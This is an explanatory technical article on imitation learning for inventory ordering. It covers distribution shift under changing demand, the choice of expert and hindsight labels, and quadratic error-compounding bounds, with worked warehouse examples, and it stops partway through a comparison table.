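# Imitation learning when demand changes: distribution shift and compounding errors

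## Imitation learning, demand processes and the two ways the data can shift

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. The expert can be a person, a scripted rule or an optimisation program. Imitation learning is usually chosen because a good objective may be hard to write down or because learning by trial and error may be unsafe (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Some of the earliest applications were in driving. Researchers have since trained such controllers to order stock for supply chains, where customers' demand affects the system as much as the controller does.

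An ordering rule copied from an expert can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Its own small errors can lead the warehouse into situations the expert never faced and so never demonstrated how to handle. Customers can also start to buy differently, regardless of who places the orders. Most of the terms needed to distinguish these two problems can be explained using a single warehouse as an example.

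### One warehouse

The warehouse stocks one product and orders more of it from a supplier once per period, say once a day. An order takes $L$ periods to arrive, and $L$ is the lead time. A run lasts $T$ periods, the horizon. Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio (2026), in *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times*, set out the standard sequence of events. At the start of period $t$ the manager looks at the stock on hand, $I_t$, and at the orders still on their way. Together these form the state. The manager then chooses an order quantity $Q_t$, the action. The order from $L$ periods ago arrives, customers ask for $D_t$ units, and the stock becomes

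$$I_{t+1} = I_t + Q_{t-L} - D_t .$$

If customers want more than the warehouse has, the outcome depends on their patience. Customers who wait create a backlog, and $I_{t+1}$ goes negative. Customers who go elsewhere are lost sales: the stock stops at zero, and the firm's records show only what it sold, not what it could have sold. Either way the period has a cost,

$$C_t = h\,[I_t + Q_{t-L} - D_t]^+ + b\,[D_t - I_t - Q_{t-L}]^+ ,$$

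where $[x]^+$ is $x$ when positive and zero otherwise, $h$ is the price of holding a leftover unit and $b$ the price of being one unit short.

Ordering decisions are better based on the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus unfilled customer orders. A manager who considered only stock on hand would order too much, because more stock is already on its way. A base-stock policy orders enough to raise the inventory position to a target, the order-up-to level $\tau$. An order placed in period $t$ cannot meet demand until period $t+L$, so the target has to cover demand over $L+1$ periods, plus some safety stock. Amiri and colleagues note that such policies are optimal with backlog, and also with lost sales if the lead time is zero. With lost sales and a positive lead time, they are a strong heuristic.

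Suppose the lead time is two days, average demand is 30 units a day and the order-up-to level is 100, which is three days' average demand plus ten. One morning the warehouse has 30 units on hand, 20 arriving today and 25 tomorrow. Its inventory position is 75, so it orders 25. Customers then ask for 60 units, but only 50 are available. If unmet demand is backlogged, the next morning's position is 25 + 25 − 10 = 40, and the warehouse orders 60. If unmet demand is lost, the position is 50, and it orders 50. As long as the order-up-to level stays fixed, each order equals the previous day's demand (or, with lost sales, the previous day's sales).

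Larger systems keep this structure. The default network in *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026), an open benchmark for inventory methods, has eleven reorder links among its suppliers, factories, distributors and retailer, so an action is a list of eleven orders. Controllers observe the last demand, any unfilled demand, the stock at each site and the schedule of incoming deliveries. These observations don't include the demand distribution, so the benchmark separates blind policies, which have to infer demand from past observations, from informed policies, which also receive the current demand model or features describing it.

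### Copying the expert

A policy is a rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. Examples are the base-stock rule and a neural network that outputs an order quantity. We write $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy and $\pi$ for the learner's. While the expert runs the system, the builder records each state and the action the expert takes in it.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats these pairs as an ordinary supervised-learning problem. A loss $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how far the learner's action in state $s$ is from the expert's. For quantities such as orders the usual loss is the squared difference; for a choice among a few discrete actions it is cross-entropy, which penalises the learner for giving the expert's choice a low probability. Training looks for the policy with the smallest average loss. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of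 Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the objective as

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

The subscript in $d_{\pi^*}$ means that this is the distribution of states that come up when the expert is in charge, averaged over the $T$ periods. In practice the builder has only a finite sample from this distribution, and keeps some demonstrations out of training to measure the held-out error, the gap between predicted and recorded actions on those demonstrations.

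Once the clone is running the warehouse, though, the states come from $d_{\hat\pi}$, the distribution that the clone's own orders produce. The firm pays for what happens there:

$$J(\hat\pi) = T\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi}}\big[C_{\hat\pi}(s)\big],$$

where $C_{\hat\pi}(s)$ is the expected one-period cost of following the clone in state $s$. A low held-out error says nothing directly about this quantity. Nor can the builder usually calculate $d_{\hat\pi}$ in advance. As Ross and colleagues point out, when the system's dynamics are unknown and complex the only way to sample it is to run the policy. That is the case for a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions determine the states it meets next.

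### Steady and changing demand

Demand is stationary if every period's demand comes from the same probability distribution. It can still be noisy. A shop that sells 14 units one day and 27 the next may have stationary demand with a mean of 20.

Demand is non-stationary when the distribution itself changes over time:

- A trend is a gradual drift, as when a growing town buys a little more bottled water each month.
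- A season is a pattern that repeats. Amiri and colleagues cite the American Thanksgiving period, when online sales reached $44.2 billion in 2025.
- A shock is a sudden jump, such as a heatwave that empties the shops of fans for a week.
- In a regime change, demand settles at a new level or follows a new pattern, for instance after a rival shop closes for good.

When demand jumps, a temporary shock and a permanent regime change can look identical that day. Amiri and colleagues observe that it is often hard to tell which one occurred even in hindsight. They model demand as piecewise stationary, meaning that its distribution stays fixed for a stretch and then changes abruptly, and they count the stretches. Barati and Hu simulate changing demand with linear trends, sine-wave seasons and step-shaped shocks. They also replay a volatile 30-day window of Walmart sales, scaled to an average of 20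 units.

A cloned policy runs into trouble when demand leaves the range that its demonstrations covered, and non-stationary demand does not always do so. A policy trained on demonstrations from three Christmases has examples of December ordering to draw on, but one whose demonstrations stop in October has none.

### Two shifts

Ross and colleagues write the state distribution as $d_\pi$, with the policy as its only subscript, because they hold the environment fixed between training and use. That is a large assumption in a warehouse. Tomorrow's stock depends on both today's order and today's demand, so the distribution is better written as $d_{\pi,F}$, where $F$ is the demand process. The demonstrations come from $d_{\pi^*,F}$. If the clone replaces the expert and demand stays the same, the states come from $d_{\hat\pi,F}$, a change called policy-induced shift. If the expert stays in charge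 but demand moves from $F$ to $F'$, the states come from $d_{\pi^*,F'}$, a change called demand shift.

The example warehouse can show each kind of shift alone. Suppose customers wait, and the expert always orders up to 100. Every recorded order then equals the previous day's demand, so a clone could learn the rule "order what customers asked for yesterday" and have zero error on held-out demonstrations. If one order then goes out ten units short, perhaps through a data-entry error, the expert's rule would find the inventory position ten too low the next morning and add ten to the order. The clone would still order only yesterday's demand, so its position after ordering would stay at 90 permanently, even with no change in the demand process.

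In the demand shift example, the learner copies the expert's rule exactly, including its target of 100, but average demand rises from 30 to 45 a day. Demand over three days now averages 135 units, so the warehouse runs a permanent backlog. The table gives the average stock at the end of a day, minus any backlog, in the four possible cases.

| Who orders | Demand averages 30, as in training | Demand averages 45 |
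|---|---|---|
| Expert's rule, target 100 | 10 | −35 |
| Clone after its uncorrected error | 0 | −45 |

The effects add in this example, but they may not in real systems. A perfect copy of a fixed-target policy protects against only one of them, because it keeps the same target when demand rises. A planner who noticed the rise would move the target to about 145 and order 45 more units at the same inventory position. The demand change therefore alters the correct order in a given state as well as which states occur.

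In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs while the correct answer for each input stays the same. The imitation-learning literature nearly always uses the term for shift caused by the learner's own actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces this shift to feedback from those actions into the learner's later inputs. Its example is a car that learns from human driving that whoever was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. This rule predicts recorded behaviour very well, but on the road one mistaken touch of the brake leads the car to brake again. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in the same sense, for a robot whose wrong actions carry it further from its training data. Demand shift fits the statistical definition only if the expert's answer to each input stays the same,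 which depends on what the input contains. Barati and Hu report that imitation does well in steady demand and degrades under "demand shift", a problem that most theory about covariate shift in imitation learning does not cover.

The two shifts can overlap. With lost sales, the firm observes sales, not demand, so a clone that keeps too little stock also records too little demand, and a blind policy may then order even less. The policy can also change demand itself. Barati and Hu include a goodwill setting in which any stockout cuts average demand by 10 percent and each period without one raises it by 1 percent, within fixed limits. Recovering from a single stockout takes almost eleven periods without another, and they calculate that goodwill erodes unless the warehouse avoids stockouts in about 91 percent of periods. Outside cases like these, the policy does not affect demand.

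### ALVINN and the road back to the centre

Researchers ran into both problems early. ALVINN was a small neural network, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera and laser images. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes the first version, which was trained on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads and drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau hoped to train the network next on real images while a person drove, but he foresaw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

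A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so Pomerleau's recordings contained no examples of steering back from an error. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how he created them. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres out of place or turned by up to six degrees. A simple steering model then adjusted the driver's steering direction to bring the van back. The network learned to drive a road from about five minutes of a person's driving, and could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The method worked because the correct steering could be calculated from geometry, even for positions the driver had never been in. Someone building an inventory system can alter recorded stock levels in the same way, but needs a way to find out what the expert would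 have ordered at those levels.

The same paper describes a failure unrelated to straying from the centre. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. More practice at recovering on the original run would not have included a ditch on the left. Similarly, corrections gathered under steady demand contain no examples of a surge.

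### The builder's decisions

Someone who wants to clone an ordering policy has to settle several questions, roughly in order. The first is which expert to copy and what to record, since the clone can use only the information in its observations. The next is how quickly small errors add up over the horizon, which depends on whether the policy chooses from a short list or sets order quantities that can be slightly wrong. If errors grow too fast, the expert may have to label the states that the clone reaches, as in the DAgger procedure. Once these questions are settled, the builder can ask how a change in demand would affect the policy, how large the losses have been when researchers measured them, and which tests would reveal the weakness before deployment. If the tests do reveal it, the builder has to decide whether to broaden the training demand, give the policy better information about current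 demand, or return some of the decisions to a planner.

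## Choosing the expert and collecting its decisions

The expert with the best results is not always the best one to copy, because a clone can reproduce an expert's decisions only as far as the clone's own observations explain them. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) reviews the experts that researchers have copied in scheduling, routing and similar problems, where each decision is a choice among a huge number of combinations. It separates human experts from algorithms and sorts the algorithms by how they treat an uncertain future. A myopic expert ignores the future, while a deterministic expert plans for a single forecast. A two-stage stochastic expert looks for the action that does best on average over a sample of possible futures, and a multi-stage expert also plans how later decisions will adapt. A full-information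 expert plans with the outcomes that occurred, which is possible only after the fact.

For someone building an ordering policy, the practical choice is among four experts.

| Expert | Information it uses | Cost of a label | What a clone can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human planner | The firm's records, plus things outside them, such as a customer's phone call | High, with few examples of rare events | Habits that depend on recorded information |
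| Simple ordering rule | Inventory position and a few demand statistics | Almost nothing | The whole rule, including its mistakes |
| Rolling-horizon optimiser | Current state and a forecast or sampled futures | One optimisation per decision, often slow | Nearly everything, if the clone sees the same forecast |
| Clairvoyant planner | Current state and actual future demand | One optimisation per past demand sequence or per state | The part that present information predicts |

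### What each expert offers

Human planners consider things that no model includes, but Gawas and colleagues note that planners can be inconsistent and that large sets of their decisions are hard to collect. A small set can still help. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordering model for the Chinese retailer JD.com on an optimiser's decisions. The model was too cautious before a major sales promotion because ordinary weeks dominated its training data. In tests on data from the promotion, its total cost was 9.9 percent below that of JD.com's existing system. After further training on a small set of planners' decisions, the saving rose to 11.2 percent.

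The usual simple rule is the base-stock policy. If daily demand is roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the manager reviews stock every $R$ days, the order-up-to level is

$$\tau = \mu (R+L) + \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{b}{b+h}\right)\sigma\sqrt{R+L},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The fraction $b/(b+h)$ is the critical ratio, the probability of covering demand that best balances shortage and holding costs. With $h=1$ and $b=9$ it is 0.9. A mean of 30, a standard deviation of 4.5, daily reviews and a two-day lead time then give a target of 100, as in the example warehouse. A clone can match this rule exactly if it observes the inventory position. There is little to gain, since the rule already runs instantly, but its labels are a cheap way to start training or to check the code.

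A rolling-horizon optimiser plans several periods ahead, carries out the first period's decision, and plans again when the next period begins. It can be too slow for daily use, which is a good reason to clone it. Gawas and colleagues used a simulated clinic to measure how much worse the clone performs than the optimiser. About 100 patients phone in turn for appointments with four physicians, and a receptionist must assign or reject each one immediately. The penalty is 200 for rejecting an urgent patient and 50 for rejecting any other. Urgent patients tend to call late, so a good policy reserves appointments for them. The researchers collected about 400,000 labels from each expert and trained the same small neural network on each set.

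| Expert copied | Clone's mean cost | Urgent patients the clone rejected | Training time, including labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information | 2,137 | 15.0% | 0.5 hours |
| Deterministic | 1,962 | 11.4% | 1 hour |
| Two-stage, 5 sampled futures | 1,758 | 7.7% | 3.8 hours |
| Two-stage, 30 sampled futures | 1,679 | 6.0% | 23.7 hours |

The full-information expert had the lowest mean cost, 1,299, but its clone did worst, with a cost 65 percent higher than the expert's. The two-stage expert with 30 futures had a mean cost of 1,647, and its clone came within 2 percent of that. Gawas and colleagues acknowledge that stochastic experts may have a smaller advantage in problems without late urgent calls, which make planning ahead more valuable. They also found that labels need not be perfect. When the solver could stop within 2 percent of the optimum rather than 1 percent, training time fell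 by more than half and the clone's cost rose by only 0.2 percent.

### Why foresight does not transfer

A one-day example shows why the best expert had the worst clone. A warehouse has no stock, its order arrives immediately, and demand is equally likely to be 10 or 30 units. Each leftover unit costs 1 to hold, and each unit short costs 9. A clairvoyant planner orders 10 when demand will be 10 and 30 when it will be 30, at no cost. A policy without foresight has to order the same quantity in both cases.

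| Order | Cost if demand is 10 | Cost if demand is 30 | Mean cost | Mean squared difference from the clairvoyant's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 180 | 90 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 200 |

Squared-error training leads to an order of 20 because the average label for a given observation minimizes squared error. More data only makes the estimate of that average more precise. The best order is 30, the smallest quantity that covers demand with a probability of at least 0.9. Held-out error also ranks the policies wrongly, since it makes ordering 20 look twice as accurate as ordering 30 even though it costs five times as much.

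Copying the most common label can be just as bad. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, give the example of a sailor who picks one of two routes before knowing the wind. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions.) The first route takes 100 units of time in an east wind and 50 in a west wind, and the second takes 1 and 51. The wind is from the west 51 percent of the time, so the first route is more often the better one in hindsight, but only by one unit. A learner that copied the most common label would always take the first route and average 74.5 units, while the second route averages 26.5.

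In the one-day problem, changing the loss is enough. Gawas and colleagues describe a regret loss, which measures how much more the learner's decision costs than the expert's under the demand that occurred. The clairvoyant expert's cost is zero here, so regret equals the warehouse's cost, and a learner trained with this loss on the same demand records orders 30.

Lead times make the problem harder. In the earlier warehouse example, orders take two days to arrive, demand averages 30 a day and customers wait if stock runs out. A clairvoyant orders exactly what customers will ask for on the day the order arrives, so it never needs safety stock. If the builder records the clairvoyant's own run and each day's demand is independent of the last, nothing the clone observes predicts the size of the clairvoyant's order. The clone therefore learns to order the average of 30 a day, whatever its stock.

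If the builder instead asks for the clairvoyant's decision at many different stock levels, each label equals the next three days' demand minus the inventory position (or zero if the position is already higher). The clone then learns to order up to about 90, so it corrects its errors but still lacks the ten units of safety stock. Gawas and colleagues found a similar partial improvement in the clinic. DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches, cut the full-information clone's cost by 8.5 percent, to 1,957. Clones of the other experts improved by less than 1 percent, but the best of them still had a much lower cost, at 1,674.

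### Scoring actions instead of copying them

Sinclair and colleagues propose hindsight learning, which uses clairvoyant planning without copying the clairvoyant planner's actions. It suits problems where the only unknown is an input, such as demand, that the decisions do not affect. The builder can then replay any recorded demand sequence against any policy and calculate what would have happened.

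For each action $a$ available in state $s$, the method adds this period's cost to the lowest cost that a planner with full foresight could achieve afterwards. It averages the total over many demand sequences and only then chooses an action. Written with costs,

$$Q^{\dagger}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(s,a,D_t) + H(s', D_{t+1},\dots,D_T)\big], \qquad \pi^{\dagger}(s) = \arg\min_a Q^{\dagger}(s,a),$$

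where $s'$ is the next state and $H$ is the lowest cost in hindsight from there on. In the one-day example the scores are the mean costs of 90, 50 and 10, so the method orders 30. Calculating the scores at every live decision would be slow, so Sinclair and colleagues train a neural network on them. They run the current policy on a recorded sequence, score every action in each state it reaches, add the scores to the data and retrain.

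The scores are still too optimistic, because they assume perfect foresight from the next period on. Suppose the warehouse could pay a fee of 5 today to see tomorrow's demand before ordering. The fee is worth paying, since the best order without foresight costs 10 a day on average. But the scores already treat tomorrow's order as perfect, so paying seems to save nothing. The policy therefore never pays the fee and loses an average of 5 a day.

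Sinclair and colleagues define hindsight bias as the amount by which the scores understate the cost of the action they favour, minus the amount by which they understate the cost of the truly best action. If the scores understate every action's cost by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. The policy's total excess cost is at most the sum of the expected biases in the states it visits. For some problems, including packing items of random size into bins, this excess stays bounded however long the horizon. They also prove that for other problems it grows in proportion to the horizon.

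The method's results varied by problem. In a hiring problem with 100 candidates, a policy trained on a single recorded sequence came within 3 percent of the optimum. In an airline-booking problem with 100 requests, the learned policy fell 13 percent short, compared with 4.5 percent for the exact hindsight scores. Sinclair and colleagues attribute the difference to relevant states that training had not sampled. They also tested the method on 44 days of real requests to five cloud-computing clusters, where demand shifted during the test. The method used fewer machines on average than the standard packing rule in all five clusters, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

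### Learning delivery routes from hindsight

In *Combinatorial Optimization and Machine Learning for Dynamic Inventory Routing*, Greif, Bouvier and colleagues (2024) copy a clairvoyant's actions more directly. In their problem, one vehicle supplies ten customers. Each period, the policy chooses which customers to visit and in what order, and the vehicle fills each visited customer's stock to capacity. Demand then appears, and any unmet demand is lost.

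A neural network that outputs routes directly could easily produce impossible ones, so the policy has two parts. A statistical model gives each customer a prize, based on the customer's stock, the last 50 demands and any other useful features. A standard solver then finds the route with the highest total prize minus travel costs, within the vehicle's capacity. Greif and colleagues prove that in every state, some set of prizes makes the solver choose an optimal decision. The proof uses a large positive prize for each customer worth visiting and a large negative one for each of the rest.

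To make a label, they take a demand sequence, solve the whole routing problem from the current state with that demand known, and keep the first period's route, $\bar u$. This says which route to take but not which prizes would produce it, so the loss has to compare routes. Let $g(u)$ list the customers that route $u$ visits, $c(u)$ be its travel cost and $\theta$ be the prizes. The loss, a version of what mathematicians call a Fenchel–Young loss, is

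$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\bar u) = \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_u \big\{(\theta+Z)^{\top} g(u) - c(u)\big\}\Big] - \big\{\theta^{\top} g(\bar u) - c(\bar u)\big\}.$$

Without the random noise $Z$, this loss would be the margin by which the solver's best route beats the expert's at the current prizes. A small change in prizes usually doesn't change the chosen route, so it gives little information about how to adjust them. Adding noise makes the solver's average decisions change gradually with the prizes. The gradient for each customer is the fraction of the time the solver visits that customer under noisy prizes, minus 1 if the expert visits and 0 otherwise. Training therefore raises the prize of a customer whom the expert visits and the solver skips.

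If different futures give different labels in similar states, training pulls the solver's visit frequency towards the share of futures in which the clairvoyant expert visits. The resulting route is always feasible, whereas an average of several routes may not be. However, the share does not measure how much a missed visit would cost.

The method of collecting labels greatly affected the trained policy's cost. The fastest method solved each six-period sequence once and kept all six routes, which took 29 hours of processor time. But stock left after the last period has no value to the clairvoyant, so it cut deliveries towards the end. A policy trained on those labels cost 56 percent more than the clairvoyant. Keeping only first-period routes, from a sample of starting states, reduced the excess to 26 percent but took 162 hours. Labelling the states that the learner reached took 304 hours and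 gave 25 percent. Using five sampled futures per state reduced the average excess to 23 percent, although results differed widely between demand patterns. A rolling-horizon planner that used average demand cost 33 percent more than the clairvoyant.

Hindsight labels have also worked in ordinary stock ordering. Gawas and colleagues describe how *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (2023), by Qi and colleagues, trained a network on full-information solutions. Zhao and colleagues report that the network did well in simulations and in field trials at JD.com.

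Zhao and colleagues' own labels use hindsight in a more limited way. Their optimiser replays past demand to test different order sizes, measured in days of average demand. For each product category, it picks the one number of days that minimises the value of stock while keeping lost sales under a cap. They adjust the cap until stock turns over about as fast as it does in the real business. Because the number is fixed for the whole replayed period, the label cannot follow each day's random demand. In tests on historical data, the finished model, which also had a round of trial-and-error learning, cost 5 percent more than the optimiser's decisions, while JD.com's existing system cost 16 percent more.

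### Hidden information that history can reveal

Some of what an expert knows stays true for a long time. For example, a planner may know that a new housing estate has raised demand for the year, and a clone could infer this from sales. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study such cases in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, where only the expert sees a context that stays fixed for the run.

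Their simplest test has five levers, one of which is correct. The expert knows which one and rarely errs. The learner sees only noisy feedback after each pull. Suppose the expert is right 95 percent of the time and the feedback 70 percent. The learner pulls a lever at random and gets a negative signal, so the probability that this lever is correct should fall from 20 to about 10 percent. In the demonstrations, however, whoever pulled a lever was nearly always right. A clone that applies this pattern to its own pull puts the probability at 89 percent and pulls the same lever again. In symbols, with $c$ the correct lever, $a_i$ the pulls and $o_i$ the feedback, the clone calculates

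$$p(c \mid \text{history}) \propto p(c)\prod_i \pi^*(a_i \mid c)\,P(o_i \mid a_i, c),$$

when it should leave out the factor $\pi^*(a_i \mid c)$, because the expert did not choose those pulls.

Swamy and colleagues call the result latching. Cloning worked at some noise levels, but at others the clone was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps. A slight change in the noise could determine whether it worked. A learner trained on its own states matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. In a simulated running task, a clone that also saw the last five steps did worse than one that saw only the present, while DAgger had no such sharp decline.

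A warehouse clone can latch onto its own past orders in the same way. While a clairvoyant expert is ordering, outstanding orders equal upcoming demand, so large ones are good evidence that demand will be high. Once the clone takes over, the outstanding orders reflect only its own earlier guesses.

The learner can catch up with the expert in the long run only if it can eventually infer the context from the history and recover from early mistakes at limited cost. It may be able to infer a lasting rise in demand from the history, but not the random part of next week's demand. The missing information may also never appear in the learner's data, as when a driver reacts to car horns and the recording has no sound. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for deciding whether imitation is possible when the expert and the learner observe different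 things.

Copying hindsight decisions directly is therefore safe when nearly every future plausible from the clone's observations leads to the same decision. A builder can check this by labelling one state under several sampled futures and comparing the labels. If they disagree widely, copying a planner without foresight or learning from averaged costs is better. Learning from averaged costs works only if the hindsight bias is small and demand does not depend on the orders. Replaying past demand is also unreliable if stockouts drive customers away or if the records show only sales.

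### What to record

The record should contain everything the expert used, as it stood when the expert decided: stock, outstanding orders with their arrival dates, unfilled demand, prices and planned promotions. Figures corrected later would give the clone information the expert never had. The record should also flag periods with stockouts, because sales understate demand in those periods. If the expert is an optimiser, the record should include the planning horizon, the sampled future scenarios and the solver's tolerance.

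The record should also include the expert's forecast and its date. The expert can order different amounts at the same stock level simply because the forecast changed, and without the forecast that difference looks like noise.

Recording the expert's internal targets, such as the order-up-to level or the intended days of stock, shows what the expert was trying to achieve. Orders alone may not reveal these targets, as with the example warehouse's fixed target of 100. Recording them also lets the builder clone the target instead of the order, and shows what the expert wanted when a full truck or a supplier's limit reduced the order.

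Finally, each decision needs a record of the demand conditions at the time: the level, any trend, the season, and whether a promotion or shock was under way. A large number of labels can still cover few demand conditions. For example, a year of daily decisions for 1,000 products gives 365,000 labels but covers only one December. An algorithmic expert can fill such gaps by ordering against simulated demand. A human planner can answer questions about hypothetical cases, though the answers may differ from what the planner would do under pressure.

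## How small errors add up when actions are discrete

After cloning a policy, the builder can usually judge it only by $\varepsilon$, the share of held-out decisions on which the clone disagrees with the expert. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, how much more will the clone's decisions cost over a month than the expert's? This is easiest to answer when actions are discrete, because the clone then either matches the expert exactly or doesn't. Discrete means the policy picks from a short list, such as which of two suppliers to use or whether to order zero, one or two pallets. The results below assume that demand and the rest of the system stay as they were in training.

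### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the basic result. Scale the costs so that every period costs between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the clone's average disagreement rate on the states that the expert visits over $T$ periods. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

A short proof runs the expert and the clone side by side, with the same starting stock and the same customers.

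1. Until the clone first chooses differently from the expert, the two warehouses are identical and cost the same.
2. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the disagreement rate on the states that the expert reaches in period $t$. The clone can first depart from the expert in period $t$ only if it disagrees in the state the expert has reached, so the probability of this is at most $\varepsilon_t$.
3. From then on the clone may be anywhere. At worst it pays 1 in each of the remaining $T-t+1$ periods while the expert pays nothing.
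4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t (T-t+1)$, which is no more than $T\sum_t \varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$.

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of periods in which a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of periods in which it can keep costing money. The second factor disappears if a run can fail only once. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the original proof to tasks that either succeed or fail, and gets $T\varepsilon$. More generally, if the total cost of a run cannot exceed $R$, step 3 adds at most $R$ and the bound becomes $RT\varepsilon$.

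The bound is measured in units of the worst possible daily cost, so a bound of 9 may be far more than nine ordinary days' costs. If a warehouse's backlog can grow without limit, its daily cost has no maximum, and the theorem applies only if the builder can cap that cost.

### How a 1 percent error becomes 13 percent

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the extra cost reaches the bound. In an inventory version, the manager has to confirm a supply contract on the first day of each 30-day run. The expert always confirms and incurs no cost. Without the contract, the shelves stay empty and each day adds a cost of 1. Suppose a clone fails to confirm in 30 percent of runs but otherwise copies the expert perfectly. The contract is one decision in 30, so the clone's held-out error is 1 percent. Its expected cost is 0.3 × 30 = 9, which equals the bound $T^2\varepsilon$.

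Errors can also build up without any single disaster. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts the next item in a sequence. It receives the correct previous item in training, but its own previous prediction in use. Something similar can happen when the planner alternates between two suppliers, using A on odd days and B on even days. Suppose the clone cannot see the date, so it learns to pick whichever supplier did not get yesterday's order, and it slips 1 percent of the time. After one slip, it picks the wrong supplier every day until it slips again, which returns it to the correct schedule.

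Let $p_t$ be the probability that the clone uses the wrong supplier on day $t$. Either it was wrong yesterday and did not slip, or it was right yesterday and slipped:

$$p_t = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1-p_{t-1}), \qquad p_0 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big).$$

Adding this up over $T$ days gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes:

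$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With $T=30$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the term $0.98^{31}$ is about 0.535, and the clone averages 15 − 11.64 + 0.5 = 3.86 wrong days in a month, or 13 percent of the days, compared with the 0.3 days expected from the held-out error.

| Days | Mistakes suggested by held-out error, $T\varepsilon$ | Expected mistakes | Bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ |
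|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 300 | 3 | 125.6 | 900 |

The growth is roughly quadratic only at first, and in the long run the clone is wrong half the time. The bound stops being informative once $T$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, here 100 days, because the cost of a run can't exceed 1 a day anyway.

Both examples assume an error rate for the clone, but a real learner might not make those errors. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that behaviour cloning loses nothing on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. The same is true of the contract, because one recorded month shows the clone what to do on day one. But they also found problems in which quadratic growth is unavoidable for any learner that has only demonstrations. In those problems, the learner doesn't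 know how the system responds to its actions, and the right rule can be different in every period.

### Counting runs instead of decisions

Most cloned policies use one rule, or one neural network, for every period. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic growth can disappear for these policies. They counted the runs that contain an error instead of the individual errors.

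Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. By the same side-by-side argument, the extra cost is at most $R\rho$. For a given $\varepsilon$, $\rho$ can be anywhere from $\varepsilon$ to $T\varepsilon$. Suppose again that $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, runs last 30 days and each day can cost up to 1. If every disagreement falls in a different run, $\rho$ is 30 percent and the bound is 9. If the clone instead disagrees every day in one run out of a hundred and never in the others, $\rho$ is 1 percent and the bound is 0.3.

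Unlike $\varepsilon$, $\rho$ has the same value whether the expert or the clone chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. A value of $\rho$ measured on the expert's states therefore also holds on the clone's.

Foster and colleagues then show that cloning can make $\rho$ small if it uses the logarithmic loss, or log loss, which is the cross-entropy that builders already use for discrete choices. The clone gives each action a probability, and training minimises

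$$\sum_{\text{runs}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

Adding logarithms over a run is the same as multiplying the probabilities of all the expert's choices in it. Training therefore picks the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most likely. The accuracy of this method depends on the number of runs, $n$, however long each one is. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

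$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon does not appear, but the result has conditions:

- The set of possible policies, $\Pi$, contains the expert's own policy.
- The total cost of a run stays between 0 and $R$.
- The size of $\Pi$, measured by $\log|\Pi|$, does not grow with the horizon. It does grow if each period has its own separate rule.
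- The expert is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice in the same state.

A warehouse that can lose money every day does not meet the second condition with a fixed $R$, since its total possible cost is $R=T$. Its bound grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much better than $T^2$. Leaving out constants and the size of the policy class, the bounds are:

| | One rule for all periods | A separate rule for each period |
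|---|---|---|
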